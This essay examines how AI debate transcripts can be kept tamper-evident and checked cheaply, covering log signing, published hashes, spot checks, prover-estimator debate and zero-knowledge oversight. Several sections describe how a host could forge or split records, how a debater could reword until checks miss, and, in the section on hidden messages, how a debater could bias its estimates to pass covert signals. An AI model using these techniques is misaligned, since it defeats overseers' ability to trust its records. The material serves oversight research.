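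1. Assume that a fair protocol exists. It must end, so there is some round *n* in which Alice first has enough information to obtain Bob's signature.
2. Bob doesn't trust Alice, so he takes part in round *n* only if he already obtained her signature in an earlier round.
3. Bob could therefore have stopped after that earlier round with Alice's signature, leaving her without his. The protocol was not fair after all.

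Slow networks make the problem worse because Alice can't tell a late message from a refusal, but the problem exists even without them. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a similar result for synchronous systems, in which messages arrive within a known time. These systems also have no solution unless everyone trusts some particular process in advance.

The preprint *Two Party Fair Exchange* claims to achieve "a notion of Strong Fairness" with no third party. That notion may differ from the definition of fairness used in the impossibility proof, in which case the protocol wouldn't contradict the proof.

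### A third party that rarely has to act

Pagnia and colleagues say the third party needs to follow a known procedure, store information reliably and eventually answer every request. It doesn't have to understand the debate or decide who won. In the simplest version, both operators send it their signatures on the closing entry, and it releases them only once it has both. This works, but the third party has to take part in every debate.

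Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, in *Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures*, designed a protocol that needs the third party only if someone cheats or crashes. In outline, it would close a debate like this:

1. Alice's operator encrypts its signature so that only the third party can open it. It sends this to Bob's operator with a proof that the encrypted message leads to a valid signature.
2. Bob's operator checks the proof and does the same.
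3. The operators exchange their ordinary signatures.
4. If one signature doesn't arrive, the operator that is waiting asks the third party to recover it from the encrypted version.

Earlier protocols of this kind relied on time limits, which left an honest party waiting if they were long and exposed it to cheating if they were short. In Asokan and colleagues' design, either side can contact the third party and force a fair ending without the other's help. A typical exchange takes a few rounds and a few kilobytes. The third party still has to be honest and eventually available.

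Debates can use a simpler method that needs no special encryption. Pagnia and colleagues mention contracts for which the third party may issue a replacement for a missing signature. The rules of a debate could likewise accept the third party's signature in place of a missing receipt. If Bob's operator won't acknowledge the last turn, Alice's operator sends that turn to the third party, which forwards it, waits until the deadline and then closes the log itself.

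The deadline should depend on when a message reaches the third party. Pagnia and colleagues point out that only the receiver knows when a message arrived. If the deadline depended on when Bob received Alice's last turn, his operator could claim it came too late, and she couldn't refute it.

None of these protocols can force a debater to write a turn or reveal a hidden answer, so the rules still need a penalty for refusing. The protocols can, however, give the honest side evidence that it did its part. Pagnia and colleagues call this weak fairness when the evidence goes to an outside body that can put things right. Weak fairness may be enough for a debate that a reviewer will read later anyway.

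### Publishing the head and keeping the text private

A timestamp authority signs a hash together with the current time. The stamp proves that someone had the hash by then, but not that it was the only version stamped. A host could obtain valid stamps for the answers "two weeks" and "ten weeks" on the same afternoon and decide later which to show.

A public blockchain makes that trick easier to catch, because everyone can see what an account has published. Agent Flight Recorder (Bindschaedler and colleagues, September 2026) publishes log heads this way and treats the first head published for each batch as the real one. A second, conflicting head from the same account is evidence of misconduct. Readers still have to know which account to check, and a host might publish its second version from another account. The researchers suggest that each operator name its account in a signed public statement.

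The time of publication also helps when someone steals a signing key. A thief who takes Bob's key in June can sign a false turn and date it March. Figuera's solution is to judge a signature by when the log added the entry, not by the date the signer wrote in it.

### What Agent Flight Recorder adds

Bindschaedler and colleagues designed the system for disputes between organisations, such as when one company's agent gives another company's agent a task that causes harm. Ordinary monitoring tools rely on the operator to cooperate. The researchers cite CloudTrail, Amazon's service for recording activity in its cloud, which publishes hashes of its logs but requires customers to trust Amazon. An operator that is a party to the dispute can't be relied on in this way. A developer whose model loses a debate is in the same position if it runs the host.

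Their recorder intercepts each action and stores it under eight headings:

- the action that the model proposed
- the safety rules that the software checked
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- what the command changed
- the sources that the agent had read
- the versions of the software
- the agent that delegated the task

It leaves out the model's private reasoning, partly because providers may forbid users from logging it, so a debate would need an extra field to record that reasoning.

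The researchers tested how well each layer of protection detected tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 events:

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | All layers, with published heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Split view | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The hash chain missed edits and deletions of the last event, because no later event contained its hash. Only published heads exposed split views. The last column is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test compared a false history with a head that the original recorder had already published, and any working hash function would reveal the difference. The test would not catch a host that published the false version first.

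In the paper's measurements, the full system added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to plain logging, which already took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes. The abstract mistakenly presents the totals, about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, as the amount added. Both the added amount and the total are negligible for a debate turn that takes a model several seconds to write. Most of the evidence comes from synthetic data, with a check on 38 real events from a coding agent.

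Publishing more often costs more but leaves an intruder less time to rewrite recent events. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and assumed typical fees. Publishing every 10 events would cost $22.95 per 100,000 events on a cheap secondary network and, at one event per second, leave a 10-second gap. Publishing every 1,000 would cost 23 cents and leave a gap of about 17 minutes. On Ethereum's main network, each publication would cost about $6.89, which is affordable for an important debate that publishes only its closing head.

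Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that, of the options they compared, only a blockchain doesn't require the parties to agree in advance on whom to trust. This matters less in a debate, because the participants have to agree on the rules before they start and can choose a timestamp authority or a list of witnesses then. The researchers say such options may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already agreed on an auditor, but they didn't test them against the blockchain. A blockchain seems most useful when nobody knows who will read the debate or whom that reader will trust.

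Publishing a head doesn't preserve the text either, so somebody still has to keep a copy. An operator can also delay publication while it decides what to keep, so someone outside has to notice when a head is late.

### When one developer runs both debaters

In practice, the two debaters will often be copies of one model run by one developer. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, calls this singular governance, in which one organisation governs every agent and can change the whole system without asking anyone. The report distinguishes it from federated governance, in which several organisations operate under agreed rules and none can change the whole system alone.

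When the developer holds both debaters' keys, two signatures don't show that two independent parties signed. The developer can write a concession for Bob, sign it with Bob's key, countersign it with Alice's and close the debate with both signatures. Keeping the keys on separate machines doesn't help if the same company owns the machines. The joint signatures that Xing and colleagues require in VCT have the same weakness. Making Alice and Bob exchange receipts through a fair-exchange protocol wouldn't help either, because those protocols protect parties from each other, and here the developer controls both.

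Countersigned copies therefore give no more protection than leaving the record with the host. The other arrangements still help, but only from the moment when something leaves the developer's control:

- If an outside custodian receives the finished transcript, the developer can edit any turn before handing it over.
- If the custodian receives each turn as the debate proceeds, the developer can no longer change turn 4 in response to turn 6.
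- If witnesses sign a head after every turn, they provide the same protection without seeing the text. With five witnesses and four required signatures, the developer needs at least three dishonest witnesses to sustain two versions.

Even live delivery doesn't stop the developer from rehearsing the whole debate, editing it and then releasing the finished turns one at a time. Seeds that depend on a public value released later make this harder, but only if a reviewer reruns the models to check that the developer used them.

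It would be better for an outside organisation to operate one of the debaters with its own key. If that organisation has the weights, it can run Bob on its own machines, and the two signatures come from parties that can disagree. Many developers won't share their weights, in which case the organisation could send Bob's prompts to the developer's service and sign the replies. The developer could still tamper with a reply before sending it, but not afterwards. Under either arrangement, Bob would share Alice's blind spots because they are the same model.

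The witnesses also need to be independent. If five organisations all depend on the developer for money, they may give way to the same pressure. If they all run the same software on the developer's cloud service, they may fail in the same attack.

### Confidentiality and lost keys

A debate may contain personal information, trade secrets or instructions for something dangerous. Each extra copy of the transcript makes it less likely to be lost but more likely to leak. Witnesses avoid this tradeoff because they receive only heads, although the number and timing of the heads still reveal when the debate took place and how long it lasted.

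An outside custodian can store encrypted text while others hold the key, but if the only key holder loses it, nobody can read the record. Figuera acknowledges that an owner who loses the decryption key can no longer read any past receipts, and leaves backup keys to future work.

Splitting the key among several holders helps. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing its part and a 5% chance of leaking it:

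| Arrangement | Chance that nobody can read the record | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| One holder with the whole key | 5% | 5% |
| Three holders, each with the whole key | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| Three holders, any two of whom can rebuild the key | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The last arrangement is better than a single holder on both counts. In a debate between two companies, the two operators and an outside custodian could each hold one part. Neither operator could then read the other's private notes alone, or block the reviewer if the custodian cooperated. If one developer runs both debaters, this split would give it two of the three parts, so outside organisations should hold at least two instead.

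A reviewer often needs only part of a record. Agent Flight Recorder computes a key for each batch of events from a master secret, then a separate key for each event from the batch key. An operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand, and the auditor can't derive the other keys. This works only if the operator chooses what to disclose, because if a court orders the operator to hand over the batch key, whoever receives it can read the whole batch.

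### Deletion and legal retention

Copies held by several parties are hard to delete. The rules should specify who can order a deletion, how each custodian confirms it, and what remains in the log.

Custodians who store encrypted text can destroy the key instead. In Agent Flight Recorder, that means destroying or re-encrypting the key material for a whole batch, which affects every other event in it. Using a separate, unrelated key for each turn would avoid this but require storing more keys. According to Bindschaedler and colleagues, whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, depends on the jurisdiction, the retention policy and whether the remaining data can still identify someone.

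Nobody can delete a head from a public blockchain. Publishing only hashes is therefore much safer than publishing encrypted text, which anyone could read if the key leaked years later.

The law will also require some AI systems to keep logs. According to Zhang's summary of the European Union's AI Act, Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Article 19 requires that the logs be kept for at least six months. Zhang gives the starting date as 2 August 2026, but the European Union has since postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

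These duties would apply to a debate that forms part of a high-risk system, but probably not to a laboratory experiment. Article 12 doesn't require hashes, signatures or a blockchain, so a provider could comply while keeping a log it can still edit. Six months may also be too short for a debate that nobody judges at the time. Until the period for challenging the result ends, the custodians should keep the text, the keys and whatever a reviewer needs to restore the debaters.

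## Checking a fixed record afterwards with little reading

Custodians and witnesses can preserve a debate record for years, but a reviewer may have time to read only ten steps out of a million. Ten can be enough if one debater committed to the whole text in advance and the other pointed to the place to look. Without a pointer, the reviewer has to read parts of the record at random and will usually miss a rare error.

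### Pointing to one bad step

In their work on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a protocol with three steps:

1. A writes out a whole computation, ending with the answer.
2. B names one step that it considers wrong, along with the earlier entries that the step relies on.
3. The verifier reads only those entries and redoes that step. A wins if the step is right, and B wins if it is wrong.

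Suppose the traveller in the vacation debate has $3,000, and Alice claims that Alaska fits the budget. She adds up the costs line by line:

| Line | Cost | Alice's running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flights, $900 | $900 |
| 2 | Hotel, $1,100 | $2,000 |
| 3 | Car, $400 | $2,400 |
| 4 | Ferry, $350 | $2,750 |
| 5 | Whale tour, $300 | $2,550 |
| 6 | Food, $450 | $3,000 |

Bob points to line 5. The verifier adds $300 to the total in line 4, gets $3,050 and rules against Alice without looking at the hotel or the car.

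If the last total is wrong, at least one line doesn't follow from the one before, because otherwise the total would be right. An honest Bob can find such a line by redoing the sum. If Alice's sum is correct, there is no bad line for a dishonest Bob to find.

The protocol fails if Alice can edit her text after Bob points to a line. She could change line 5 to $3,050, which is correct. The error would move to line 6, which would then add $450 to $3,050 and get $3,000, but the verifier checks only line 5. She could do the same wherever Bob pointed. To prevent this, Alice should publish a signed hash of the full text before Bob replies. If the log also contains Bob's choice of line, a reviewer can carry out the check a year later with neither debater present.

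Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a version for computations that are too long to write out. A states what the computer's memory should contain halfway through, and B says which half contains the error. They repeat this on the disputed half until a single step remains. A computation of 2³⁰ steps, about a billion, takes 30 rounds. A has to fix each midpoint state before B picks a half, for the same reason as before. The verifier also reads more, because each midpoint state describes the whole memory.

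Some steps depend on human judgement. In one of the paper's examples, A reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because A estimates that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in it. If B objects, people judge only that study, and A wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

The number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the review, but it may still be impractically large. With the constants in the published protocol, the disputed step must be judged about 20 million times, even if the computation's result shifts no more than the human opinions it relies on. A practical version would have to use a much rougher comparison.

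### How many bits the verifier reads

*Debate is efficient with your time* introduces debate query complexity, the smallest number of bits a verifier must read, from the question and the debate together, to reach the right decision no matter what a dishonest debater does.

The main example is a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the value of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The verifier reads Bob's gate number, Alice's value for that gate and her values for its two inputs. For a circuit with *s* gates, this takes

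log₂(s) + 3

bits. Everyone knows how the gates connect, so the verifier knows which inputs to look up. If Alice claims that the answer is 0 but has written 1 at the final gate, Bob can point to that gate instead.

With 2³⁰ gates, the verifier reads 30 + 3 = 33 bits, while Alice's text is about 134 megabytes. If Alice commits to her text with a Merkle root, each of the three values also needs a proof of 30 hashes. At 32 bytes per hash, the proofs take 3 × 30 × 32 = 2,880 bytes, which is more than 46,000 times smaller than the text.

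If Alice gave each gate its own place in the Merkle tree, the lowest level of hashes alone would fill 34 gigabytes. Grouping the values in blocks of 256 shrinks that level to 134 megabytes and each proof to 22 hashes.

The debate is much shorter if the debaters don't write out every gate. Instead, they start at the final gate and take turns choosing which input to follow, until they reach a bit of the original question. The verifier reads one bit for each level of the circuit, plus the bit they reached. This saves at most two bits compared with the other method and can take far more. With 1,000 levels, the verifier reads 1,001 bits instead of 33.

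The paper's main theorem is that the problems debate can decide when the verifier reads O(log n) bits, where *n* is the length of the question, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. This class extends PSPACE, the problems solvable with polynomial memory, by allowing a polynomial-length "advice" text that depends only on the question's length.

The proof has two directions. If an ordinary debate can settle a problem, Alice can also write out the judge's calculation of who won, and Bob can point to a faulty step in it, so the verifier reads only a logarithmic number of bits. Conversely, a verifier that reads so few bits can reach only a polynomial number of places in the debate, whatever values those bits have. The debaters can therefore skip the rounds it could never read, and the advice can be a table of everything it might do.

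No verifier can do much better. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, the verifier has to read at least log₂(n) bits, which is about 20 for a million-bit question. Choosing at random which bits to read saves no more than about three bits. Harder problems can take more than 20, although the paper's conclusion presents 20 as the number needed however hard the problem is. If the judge's calculation uses n² gates, for instance, the formula gives 43 bits.

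These counts measure only the verifier's reading. Alice may have to write a billion values, and Bob has to find the incorrect one. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. The researchers leave open what happens when the debaters have less, and whether debates between real language models would need so little reading. In a natural-language debate, a single step may be a paragraph that makes sense only in context.

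### Random spot checks

If Bob is absent or unreliable, a reviewer can open some turns at random. With one bad turn in a record of 1,000, opening 20 finds it with probability 20/1,000, or 2%. The chance improves quickly if there are more bad turns:

| Bad turns in 1,000 | Chance that 20 openings find one | Openings needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 950 |
| 10 | 18% | 258 |
| 100 | 88% | 29 |

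Spot checks are useful for catching a debater that invents quotations throughout, but they rarely catch a single false premise. Barnes and Christiano similarly conclude that random checking can support an argument that is short enough to search, or one that holds unless many of its steps are wrong.

For purely mathematical claims, the debater can encode its proof so that any error spreads throughout it. The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs") shows how to do this so that a verifier can test the proof by reading only three randomly chosen bits. Each test has a fixed chance of catching a false proof, and the verifier can repeat the test to raise that chance.

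This could cover Alice's budget but not her claim that the traveller would enjoy the ferry, because the PCP theorem doesn't hold when a computation can consult a person's opinion. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) cites a broader result that, without an opponent, no method offers a short check for every computation that relies on an outside source of answers. Such a check is possible if the computation is robust, meaning that a small share of wrong answers wouldn't change its result.

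### Drawing questions from a hash

In 1992, Joe Kilian combined this kind of encoding with a Merkle tree. The prover sends the root of the tree built over its encoded proof, the verifier replies with random positions, and the prover opens them. The verifier must send the positions after it receives the root, because a prover that knew them earlier could make only those positions correct and cheat everywhere else.

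This still requires a verifier to be there to ask. Silvio Micali removed that requirement in 1994 by computing the positions from a hash, a method that Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had introduced in 1986 for identification and signatures. For a record with root *R* and *N* turns, question *j* could ask for the turn at

positionⱼ = H(R ‖ j) mod N

Anyone can recompute the positions later and confirm that Alice opened the right turns. She can't choose the positions directly, because changing any turn changes the root and therefore every position.

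A hash can pick a turn, or a question from a list the debaters agreed on beforehand, but it can't detect the kind of error an opponent looks for, such as the total in line 5 going down when it should have gone up.

Alice can also see the questions before anyone else does. If they would expose her, she can change "two weeks" to "14 days", compute a new root and get a new set of questions. Suppose each set misses the flaw 1% of the time. The chance that at least one of 500 rewordings escapes is

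1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

A laptop can try 500 versions of a short debate in moments, and the published record will show only the successful one.

The usual remedy is to open so many turns that no feasible number of attempts would help a cheater. In a very long record where 10% of the turns are bad, opening 44 turns at random brings the chance of missing every bad one below 1%. Getting that chance below 2⁻¹²⁸, a common standard in cryptography, takes 843 openings. If a debate has fewer than 843 turns, it is easier to read in full.

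Even with enough questions, the method can fail if the hash function doesn't behave like a random one. Cryptographers had known of artificial examples for years. *How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) describes an attack on a standard proof system that practical software also uses. The attack works whichever hash function draws the questions.

The attacker supplies a program that computes the hash, so the attacker can prepare for the questions. The researchers could even take an honest program, rewrite it without changing what it does, and produce a valid-looking proof of an output it never gives. A debate that uses such proofs should therefore fix the program before the debaters start and never accept a version that one of them wrote. Simple spot checks involve no program, so the attack doesn't make them unsafe in the same way, and rewording is the more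 serious problem for them.

### Drawing questions from public randomness

Alice can't test her record against questions that don't exist yet. A randomness beacon is a service that publishes an unpredictable value at set times. The debate could use one as follows:

1. Alice publishes the root of the finished record and names a future beacon value.
2. When the beacon publishes that value *v*, anyone can compute the positions as H(R ‖ v ‖ j) mod N.
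3. Alice or the custodian opens those turns. A turn that nobody opens counts as bad.

Alice now gets only one attempt, so if 10% of the turns are bad, 44 openings leave her less than a 1% chance of escaping detection.

Alice might still publish 500 roots before the deadline and later mention only the one that escaped detection, so readers need to know how many records she registered. The beacon's operator must also keep the value secret until it is due, or Alice could test her rewordings against it. If the value comes from a blockchain, someone who produces a block may be able to discard that block if they dislike the questions it leads to.

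The debaters can also create the random value themselves. In one protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a copy of each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. The random value is the sum of the two numbers with any whole part dropped, so 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3. It is random if either debater chose honestly without knowing the other's number. The method gives no protection when one dishonest developer controls both debaters.

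A single reviewer who only wants to satisfy themselves can choose which turns to open by rolling dice. The root must be public before the roll, and the reviewer must not tell Alice the choices in advance. Other people then have to trust that the reviewer didn't help her.

### Flaws that neither debater can locate

Pointing to a flawed step works only if Bob can find one. In an obfuscated argument he can't, because a few flawed steps are mixed in with many sound ones and neither side knows which are flawed. Bob may know from a better argument of his own that the conclusion is false, but he can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

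Barnes and Christiano describe how to construct one:

1. Pick a subclaim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if your answer is wrong.
2. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports your answer.
3. Defend the subclaim in the same way, and repeat.

After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected many plausible falsehoods that support its answer. As far as the researchers could tell, a debater could collect such falsehoods for every physics question they studied.

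The judge sees a long argument that one debater says is almost certainly sound and the other says almost certainly has a flaw somewhere. An honest argument can look the same. Two honest examples, each less than half written out, already had about 30 statements apiece. To side with the honest debater on a single statement, the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

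A fixed record lets someone else look for the flaw later, though it can't locate the flaw itself. If a stronger model finds a bad step two years later, nobody can dispute that the step was in Alice's original argument. To make this possible, the rules should let Bob log an objection such as "I'm 90% sure this argument contains an error, but I can't say where". If he can only name a step or stay silent, a reviewer may mistake his silence for agreement.

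### Making the opponent estimate probabilities

In one proposed solution, Bob states his uncertainty. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) revises a protocol that first appeared in 2025. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice gains only if she is right about the direction, and her reward depends on how far off Bob's estimate was.

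Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he is off by about one point. Alice therefore gains very little from a flaw she can't find herself.

An honest Alice can also lose if her argument depends on many uncertain subclaims all being true. The protocol guarantees her success only if she has an argument that meets a condition called stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of changing its answer, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of changing:

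- If two thirds of the studies on a drug show that it works, the claim that a majority do so is stable with ρ = 4.
- If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims to be true, ρ is 10.

When no stable argument exists, the protocol rejects a true claim rather than risk accepting a false one.

Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. The bound on his effort includes the factor 2³𐞥, where *q* is the number of subclaims in each round. With ten subclaims, that factor alone is about a billion, so Alice has to divide her argument into only a few subclaims per round. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds on average over many questions, so it is less reassuring to a reviewer assessing a single debate.

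According to the July 2026 version, the main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of how it defined stability. The corrected definition is based on how likely each subclaim is to change on its own, whereas the earlier one used conditional probabilities.

A record of this protocol must show that Bob gave his probabilities before Alice picked a subclaim. Otherwise he could adjust his probability for the subclaim she picked. The protocol also draws random samples from Bob's estimates to calculate the rewards. If a public beacon supplies the randomness, a reviewer can recompute the rewards.

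### Penalising fragile arguments

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same class of problems with simpler rules. Alice lists her subclaims and states whether each is true. If Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, and the debate continues with that one.

In their example, a claim counts as true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If there is really no majority, she must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers. When Bob randomly picks one of the papers that she listed as supporting the claim, he has at least a

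(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4

chance of picking one she misreported. But if Alice says that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single false report could decide the result, and Bob would have to check all 50. The rules therefore let him defeat her for relying on such a narrow margin.

The chances multiply across the levels of a debate. With three levels and a 1/4 chance at each, one run catches a false claim with probability 1/64. It takes 293 runs to have a 99% chance of catching it, and each run ends with a single human judgement. If every claim has 99 subclaims, checking the complete argument would take 99³ = 970,299 judgements. If Alice is honest, can answer every subclaim and has a robust enough argument, she never loses a run, so a single defeat is enough to reject her claim.

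Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. For an argument this sensitive at every level, a checker that is right 99% of the time needs at least 63 judgements. Their method improves on prover-estimator debate in that its guarantee applies to each question separately and Bob's best strategy doesn't depend on how Alice behaves.

Bob only has to understand how the subclaims combine. A formula then gives the probability of picking each one, so he doesn't have to know which subclaim is false or anything else about the subject. A public beacon could therefore supply his choices in a debate with no trustworthy opponent. Alice would have to fix all her answers at one level before the beacon selected which to pursue, and the next level would need a new beacon value.

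Using a hash of Alice's answers would be much less safe. After 293 runs, a false claim still has a 1% chance of passing, so Alice could reword it 500 times and almost certainly find a version that passes.

### Messages hidden in honest answers

Checking one disputed step can't reveal a pattern across many steps. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies a debater that wins honestly but uses its choice among acceptable answers to convey something else.

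In the protocol where A estimates how people would judge each step, the verifier has to tolerate small errors because honest estimates also vary. A can therefore push its estimates slightly up to signal one hidden message and slightly down to signal another, without losing the debate. Each round may carry very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

Suppose honest estimates typically miss by five percentage points in either direction, and Alice raises all of hers by one point. Nobody could detect the shift from a single estimate. Over 100 rounds, the typical error of the average falls to half a point, half the size of her shift, so the shift begins to become noticeable. Someone who knows what to look for could read the message, but a reviewer who opens only the disputed step would see an acceptable answer.

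A debater can do something similar with words by choosing which true points to mention and in what order. Readers of the transcript may then form a belief that the debate was not meant to test.

Holland and colleagues propose checking groups of consecutive rounds for a persistent bias. This limits how far a debater can shift its estimates, but it adds work for the verifier, and a message could still get through. The check also needs every estimate in those rounds, so it loses some of the savings from pointing to one step. Software could do this part of the review, since it involves comparing numbers rather than judging arguments.

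### Checking without seeing the evidence

Sometimes the reviewer shouldn't see even the disputed step. Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that uses an employee's medical records to decide whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know that the conclusion is sound but has no right to read the records.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Such proofs work well for ordinary computations. Chiesa and colleagues show that they can't work for every computation that relies on outside answers, such as a doctor's opinion or a laboratory test, even if the verifier spends as long as the original computation took.

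The argument uses a huge table of random zeros and ones. Each row stands for a possible secret, such as the structure of a molecule, and each column stands for a test. A zero means the secret passed that test. The prover claims to know a row with only zeros, and the verifier can look up any entry by naming its row and column.

Suppose the table has no row of all zeros. A cheating prover can pick any row, pretend it contains only zeros, and otherwise behave exactly like an honest prover. The verifier can detect this only by looking up an entry in that row, so it has to know which row to ask about. In an honest proof, the identity of that row is the secret, so a reliable verifier must learn the secret in at least some cases.

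Debate can reduce how much the verifier reads, but adding an opponent can't provide this kind of privacy for every problem. If both debaters know the secret, a dishonest one can reveal it to the verifier. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the verifier together are in the same position as the single verifier in the first argument.

The impossibility no longer holds if whoever supplies the outside answers signs them. The doctor signs each question together with its answer. Alice can prove that she has a complete set of signed answers that leads to her conclusion, without showing any of them. The verifier doesn't need to ask the doctor anything, so it doesn't need to know the questions. Checking signatures is an ordinary computation, and zero-knowledge proofs for ordinary computations need only a collision-resistant hash function. The proof can also be short, and it doesn't depend on an honest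 opponent.

For a debate record, the signatures have to exist before the private check begins. A doctor who gave an unsigned opinion during the debate may be unavailable a year later or may have forgotten the case. The doctor also sees the confidential questions, and everyone else has to trust that the doctor signed only genuine answers and kept the signing key safe.
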